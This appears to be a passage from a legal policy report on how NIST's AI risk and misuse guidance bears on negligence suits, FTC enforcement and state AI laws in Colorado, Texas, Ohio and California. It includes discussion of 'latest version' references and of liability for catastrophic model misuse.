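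Suppose a tester gives 200 novices an AI model and 20 percent of them complete a dangerous laboratory procedure. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 26 percent. The government's threshold is 25 percent. If an official told the tester to report 15 percent, that would be falsification, and a complaint should succeed. But the tester would have no grounds for a complaint if the official instead raised the threshold to 40 percent, even if that choice were reckless.

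The case is harder if the official leaves the threshold alone but compares it only with the central estimate of 20 percent, so the model passes. A more cautious official would use the upper end of the range, and the model would fail. Both have reported the data honestly but disagree about how much caution the uncertainty calls for. Under the 2025 order, an appointee could reject the upper figure as overly precautionary. A scientist could insist that the agency disclose the range, because the order also requires that, but could not insist that the agency act on the upper end.

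Even that protection is weaker for the cyber threshold that the NSA helps set under Trump's June 2026 order. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so Commerce's policy doesn't apply to it, and the benchmark is classified. A NIST scientist whom the NSA consulted could complain if someone at Commerce misreported the advice, but couldn't use the Commerce process to find out whether the NSA had ignored it.

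## When regulators, courts and state laws treat NIST frameworks as reasonable care

People harmed by a company can cite NIST's guidance in court as evidence that the company was careless. Regulators can cite it too, and several state legislatures have written NIST documents into laws that shield companies from liability. Revising one of those documents can therefore alter what a company must do or prove.

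### How courts decide what care was reasonable

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused them harm. Courts usually hear evidence about custom (what others in the same business do) and feasible precautions (steps that were available, affordable and likely to work).

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. For a single added precaution, P is the amount by which it would lower that probability. Suppose an AI developer could spend $5 million on a better filter, and an attack using its model would cause $10 billion in damage. If the filter would lower the probability of the attack by 1 in 1,000, it would prevent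 $10 million in expected damage, so omitting it would be negligent. If the reduction were only 1 in 10,000, the filter would prevent $1 million in expected damage, and the developer could reasonably omit it. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so the formula would not settle a case like this.

Hand had earlier ruled on industry custom in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. With radio receivers, the crews would have heard warnings of the storm, but few tug companies supplied them. Hand's court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

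Under this rule, a plaintiff can use NIST guidance to show that a precaution was known and feasible, even if hardly anyone in the industry took it. A defendant who followed the guidance has helpful evidence but can still lose. In *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), a woman had caught HIV from a transfusion in 1983, when the danger was new and poorly understood. The blood bank had followed the Food and Drug Administration's recommendations and the industry's own guidelines. According to *Industry Standards*, a chapter of a legal handbook, Colorado's Supreme Court held that this was "some evidence of due care" but not conclusive.

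The handbook also cites a Colorado case in which the court considered industry custom inconsistent with strict liability, which makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product no matter how careful the seller was. If courts applied strict liability to AI models, following NIST's guidance would help developers much less.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the Cybersecurity Framework

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices, and has long treated careless data security as one. Companies often asked whether following NIST's Cybersecurity Framework would satisfy the FTC. FTC staff (2016) gave an answer that Meade and Martin, on a legal blog, called "a resounding 'No'". Staff wrote that "there's really no such thing as 'complying with the Framework'", because the Framework is not a checklist and contains no specific requirements.

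The FTC judges whether a company's security is reasonable given the amount and sensitivity of the data it holds, its size and complexity, and the cost of better tools. FTC staff thought the NIST Cybersecurity Framework was consistent with this approach and matched past FTC cases to the framework's functions. For example, the FTC had accused Twitter of giving almost all its employees administrative control of its system, which the staff placed under Protect. It had accused the restaurant chain Dave & Buster's of having no system for detecting intrusions, which fits Detect. These were allegations, many from cases that ended in settlements, and the FTC had not charged the companies with violating the framework.

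The most important test of the FTC's authority was *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). According to the FTC, hackers broke into the hotel company's network three times in 21 months, exposing more than 619,000 payment card numbers and causing over $10.6 million in fraud losses. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never given it fair notice of what security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected the argument, pointing to a 2007 FTC guidebook that advised against many of the practices in the complaint. The guidebook wasn't binding, but Wyndham could have learned from it that its security might be unlawful. Courts could treat a NIST document as notice in the same way, though the argument would be weaker because NIST doesn't enforce the law in question.

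In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. The FTC had issued the order after an employee installed file-sharing software that exposed the personal information of about 9,300 patients. The court rejected the order because it did not tell LabMD which practices to stop or what would count as reasonable. An order to follow NIST AI 800-1 would have a similar defect. A judge couldn't easily punish a developer for failing to ensure that misuse risk was "adequately managed", because NIST never defines "adequately".

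Since *LabMD*, the FTC has written more specific orders. Its orders against the alcohol delivery company Drizly in 2023 and the web host GoDaddy in 2025 required measures such as multifactor authentication. When the FTC revised its security rule for financial companies in 2021, it declined to exempt those that follow NIST's framework.

Neither the FTC nor any court appears to have used the AI RMF to decide whether a company took reasonable care. In 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, partly because the company had not tested the system's accuracy. The AI RMF recommends such testing, but the FTC relied on the unfairness law it also uses for data security.

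### Court decisions that cite security guidance

Few court decisions seem to use NIST documents to define reasonable care. In *Cobell v. Norton* (2005), which concerned money the government held in trust for Native Americans, a trial judge examined the Interior Department's computer security against federal standards, including NIST's. He found the security so poor that he ordered the department to disconnect systems holding trust data. An appeals court reversed the order in 2006. It saw no evidence that anyone had tampered with the data or was about to, and it doubted that judges could review an agency's choices under the federal security statute. Failure to meet the standards was not enough to justify the order, even though a trustee's duties are stricter than the duty of care in an ordinary negligence case.

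In two private lawsuits over stolen bank deposits, judges consulted 2005 guidance from federal banking regulators when deciding whether a bank's security was "commercially reasonable". In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), the bank had bought a security system designed to meet the guidance but used it badly. It asked customers their security questions on almost every transaction, which gave thieves more chances to record the answers, and it didn't act on the system's warnings of suspicious transfers. The court found the security unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the bank won. It had offered the customer a system that required two employees to approve each transfer, and the customer had refused it. The guidance mattered in both cases, but the judges also examined what each bank did.

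Lawyers for victims of data breaches often allege that a company ignored NIST's framework. Most of these cases settle, and judges who rule on early motions must assume the allegations are true, so the rulings rarely establish what the framework requires.

A company can also be sued for saying it follows a NIST framework. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds for misleading investors, partly over a public statement that it followed the Cybersecurity Framework. A judge let part of the case proceed in 2024, mainly over what SolarWinds had said about passwords and access controls, and the agency dropped the case in November 2025. This kind of suit depends on whether the company's statement was true, so it could succeed even if the framework were a poor measure of good security.

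### State laws that refer to NIST or to standards

State legislatures can make the legal effect of NIST's guidance more predictable than the courts have. The table covers four laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | Operative words | Effect of following the standards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | "current version" of a listed security framework | A defense to some lawsuits after a data breach | In force |
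| Colorado, 2024 | "latest version" of the AI RMF | Helps show reasonable care; part of a defense | Enforcement blocked; replacement takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Texas, 2025 | "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile | Part of a defense | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | "national standards" | None; developers must describe how they use them | In force since January 1, 2026 |

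In Ohio, a company sued over a data breach allegedly caused by inadequate security has a defense if its written security program reasonably conforms to one of several frameworks, including NIST's. Companies don't have to use any of the frameworks, and the legislature stated that it was not creating a minimum standard. When NIST revises its framework, companies that rely on it have a year to update their programs. NIST published version 2.0 in February 2024, so they had until February 2025.

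The Colorado General Assembly (2024) required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. These companies needed a risk management policy that was "reasonable considering" the latest AI RMF or an alternative. A company that found and fixed a violation also had a defense if it was "otherwise in compliance with" listed frameworks. A judge applying those words would have faced the problem the FTC's staff described, because NIST states in the AI RMF (as reproduced by AGORA) that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist".

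The legislature postponed this law from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). The AI company xAI sued on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* reports that a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law on April 27. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14.

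The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST or any other risk framework. It requires notices, record-keeping and a chance for human review, and it expressly rules out compliance as a defense under other laws. The legislature dated the repeal of the 2024 act to January 1, 2027, so the old text may have been law since June 30, 2026, although the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) concluded that the act would never take effect. Even if the old text is law, that would make little practical difference while the state can't enforce it.

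Texas took a narrower approach. According to Ferraro and Saber's *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* (2025), its law has only a few prohibitions, all aimed at intentional harms. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant also escapes liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. The attorney general must overcome a presumption that the company used reasonable care.

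California's SB 53 is the only one of the four laws written mainly for catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must also describe how they incorporate "national standards", international standards and industry best practices, but this requirement does not name NIST. A developer could probably satisfy it by explaining that it considered the AI RMF and used only parts of it.

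The federal government could still override some of these laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) predicted that it would affect California most. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the administration needs a court or Congress to act. No federal lawsuit against SB 53 seems to have become public. A House draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". If Congress passed it, it would probably suspend SB 53, but it would not affect Ohio's data breach law.

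### What happens when the White House changes the "latest version"

Colorado's 2024 act shows the risk of referring in a law to a document that someone else can edit. Suppose the state had been able to enforce the act, and a Denver employer used AI to rank job applicants. The employer based its risk policy on AI RMF 1.0, including Govern 3.1, which recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk, so it had employees from several professions and backgrounds check the rankings. Suppose NIST then published a revision that followed the White House's 2025 directive and left out Govern 3.1.

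The employer would still have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination, because Colorado's legislature created that duty and NIST couldn't change it. But the employer could have shown more easily that it had taken care. Under version 1.0, Colorado's attorney general could have argued that an employer without a diverse review team had ignored the government's advice, and the employer could have answered that NIST lets organizations choose the practices they need. Under the revision, the employer could have disbanded the team and still followed the latest version of the framework. The attorney general could have argued on other grounds that the policy was unreasonable, but without NIST's support.

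If NIST had instead added a new test for bias, an employer whose policy had been reasonable might have fallen short of the standard as soon as the new version came out. Colorado allowed no transition period like Ohio's year. The legislature also didn't specify whether "latest" meant the version in effect when the employer ranked the applicants or when the attorney general sued. A court would probably have chosen the earlier date, since the employer couldn't have followed advice that didn't exist yet.

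Colorado had limited NIST's influence by also requiring compliance with a standard that the White House can't edit. An employer that fixed its own violation could use the AI RMF in its defense only if it also complied with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organization. The employer could instead have used another recognized framework, but only if its standards were at least as strict as the act's own requirements. The legislature did not apply this test to the AI RMF, so a version weakened by NIST would still have qualified.

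A legislature can avoid these surprises by naming a dated version, but it then has to update the law itself.

| Event | Law naming the "latest version" | Law naming version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST removes a practice | A company can drop it and still follow the named version | The practice still counts |
| NIST adds a practice | The company has to consider it, at once unless the law allows time | The practice has no effect under the law |
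| NIST withdraws the framework | Unclear; the last version might still count | Version 1.0 still counts |
| NIST corrects a mistake | The correction takes effect | The mistake remains until the legislature acts |

The choice of version would matter more in a law on catastrophic harm. A state might protect developers from lawsuits over such harm if they followed the latest AI RMF. If a president then had NIST delete the advice to stop development when catastrophic risks are present, developers could ignore that advice and keep their protection, even though neither Congress nor the state legislature had voted on the change. If the law named version 1.0 instead, the advice would still count, but the law would not include any better methods NIST later developed for testing dangerous models.

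After Colorado's repeal, laws in Montana, Texas and Ohio still refer to NIST texts that can change. Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in 2025, requires operators that let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk policy that considers the latest version of the AI RMF. The White House's directive could affect the Texas defense if NIST applied it to the Generative AI Profile.

### The delegation objection

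Some lawyers object to "latest version" laws on constitutional grounds. State constitutions give legislatures the power to make law. If a legislature adopts a document along with all its future changes, whoever edits the document is in effect making state law. Colorado voters can remove legislators who pass a bad law, but they have little influence over edits by a presidential appointee at NIST.

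State courts disagree about how far a legislature can go in writing another body's text into law. Many allow it to adopt an existing text but are suspicious of adopting future changes automatically. Some avoid the issue by reading the law as adopting only the version that existed when it passed. Colorado's constitution specifically lets the legislature tie state income tax to federal tax law as it changes "from time to time", which suggests that not everyone agreed the legislature already had that power.

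A court would probably have been more tolerant of Colorado's AI act than of a law that made the AI RMF compulsory, because companies could choose other frameworks and NIST's was only one consideration in judging whether a policy was reasonable. The Texas and Ohio laws also offer alternatives. A company that only wanted to keep its defense would have little reason to challenge these laws.

States have relied on NIST's changing texts before. Some automatically adopt each new edition of NIST's Handbook 44, which sets accuracy limits for commercial scales and fuel pumps. Under the handbook, a gasoline pump in service may be off by no more than six cubic inches in five gallons, and states that adopt the handbook can enforce that limit. The state and local officials who enforce the limits also vote on changes to them at the National Conference on Weights and Measures, but states have no such vote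 on the AI RMF.

SB 53 uses federal guidance more cautiously. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers report serious safety incidents under a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules. It must first find that the federal requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's, and it must withdraw the permission if they cease to be. If NIST published incident guidance that met this test, developers that chose to follow it would face a penalty for failing to comply. If a later administration weakened the guidance, California's own requirements would not change.

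### Whether guidance on catastrophic misuse has legal force

No court appears to have decided a negligence claim against a developer whose model someone used to cause a catastrophe. If a small group used a model to grow a dangerous virus, for example, the families of the people killed would probably cite NIST AI 800-1 in a suit against the developer.

The January 2025 draft would help the families show that the developer should have foreseen the danger, since Appendix D describes the kinds of attackers who might use a model this way. The draft would also help if the developer had skipped obvious steps, because an expert witness could testify that NIST had publicly recommended uplift studies and red-team tests, and that these were feasible. The developer might reply that few competitors ran such studies, but under *The T.J. Hooper* that would not be a complete defense.

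The developer would point out that the document is a draft. Courts can still consider a draft, particularly as evidence of what experts knew at the time, but a jury may give it less weight than final guidance. The AI RMF is final, and the families could cite its advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present. The developer would answer that the framework also does not prescribe a risk tolerance.

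NIST's guidance would be least useful if the developer had done all the recommended tests, found that the model helped novices and released it anyway. The families would say the developer should have held the model back, and the developer would say the remaining risk was within its tolerance. The January draft sets no threshold, so the jury would have to choose one after the disaster, when the danger would seem more obvious.

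The families would also face obstacles that have little to do with NIST. They would have to persuade the court that the developer owed a duty to strangers who had never used its product, and that the attackers' crime did not relieve the developer of responsibility. They would also have to show that the attackers would have failed without the model. An uplift study might help with this, but it measures the average effect on a group of novices and can't prove what helped a particular attacker.

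The Colorado and Texas laws would change little in such a case, and neither lets the families sue. Colorado's 2024 act dealt with discrimination, and its presumptions and defenses applied only in cases brought by the attorney general. Texas's AI law refers to the Generative AI Profile, which covers weapons, but only companies accused of violating that law can use the defense. The law also protects a defendant when "another person" uses the defendant's system in a prohibited way, which describes most misuse.

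SB 53 comes closest to giving such guidance legal force. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation from a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. If a developer wrote in that framework that it would complete an uplift study before every release, as NIST suggests, it could be fined for skipping one. The duty would come from the developer's own promise, which it could change by publishing a new version with its reasons. A company with more than $500 million in revenue might also accept a $1 million penalty to release a valuable model early.

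The California Legislature found, at the start of *California SB 53* (2025), that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The families' lawyers could quote this finding to support their view of what a careful developer does, but it is a statement of intent and imposes no duty of its own.

Officials can't easily steer ordinary negligence law by editing NIST's guidance, which is an advantage over a "latest version" law. For example, a developer could argue that setting a risk limit in advance was unnecessary because NIST had removed that advice. The families could still show the jury the July 2024 draft, call an expert to defend it and argue that setting a limit would have cost almost nothing. The judge and jury would decide whether the precaution was reasonable, whatever NIST had said most recently.

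New York and Illinois have joined California in enacting laws on safety frameworks and incident reports for the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and a state power to shut down AI systems in an emergency, according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026). If California adopts its own standards, it could make parts of NIST's misuse guidance binding by copying them into state law, which would not change if the federal government later edited the guidance.
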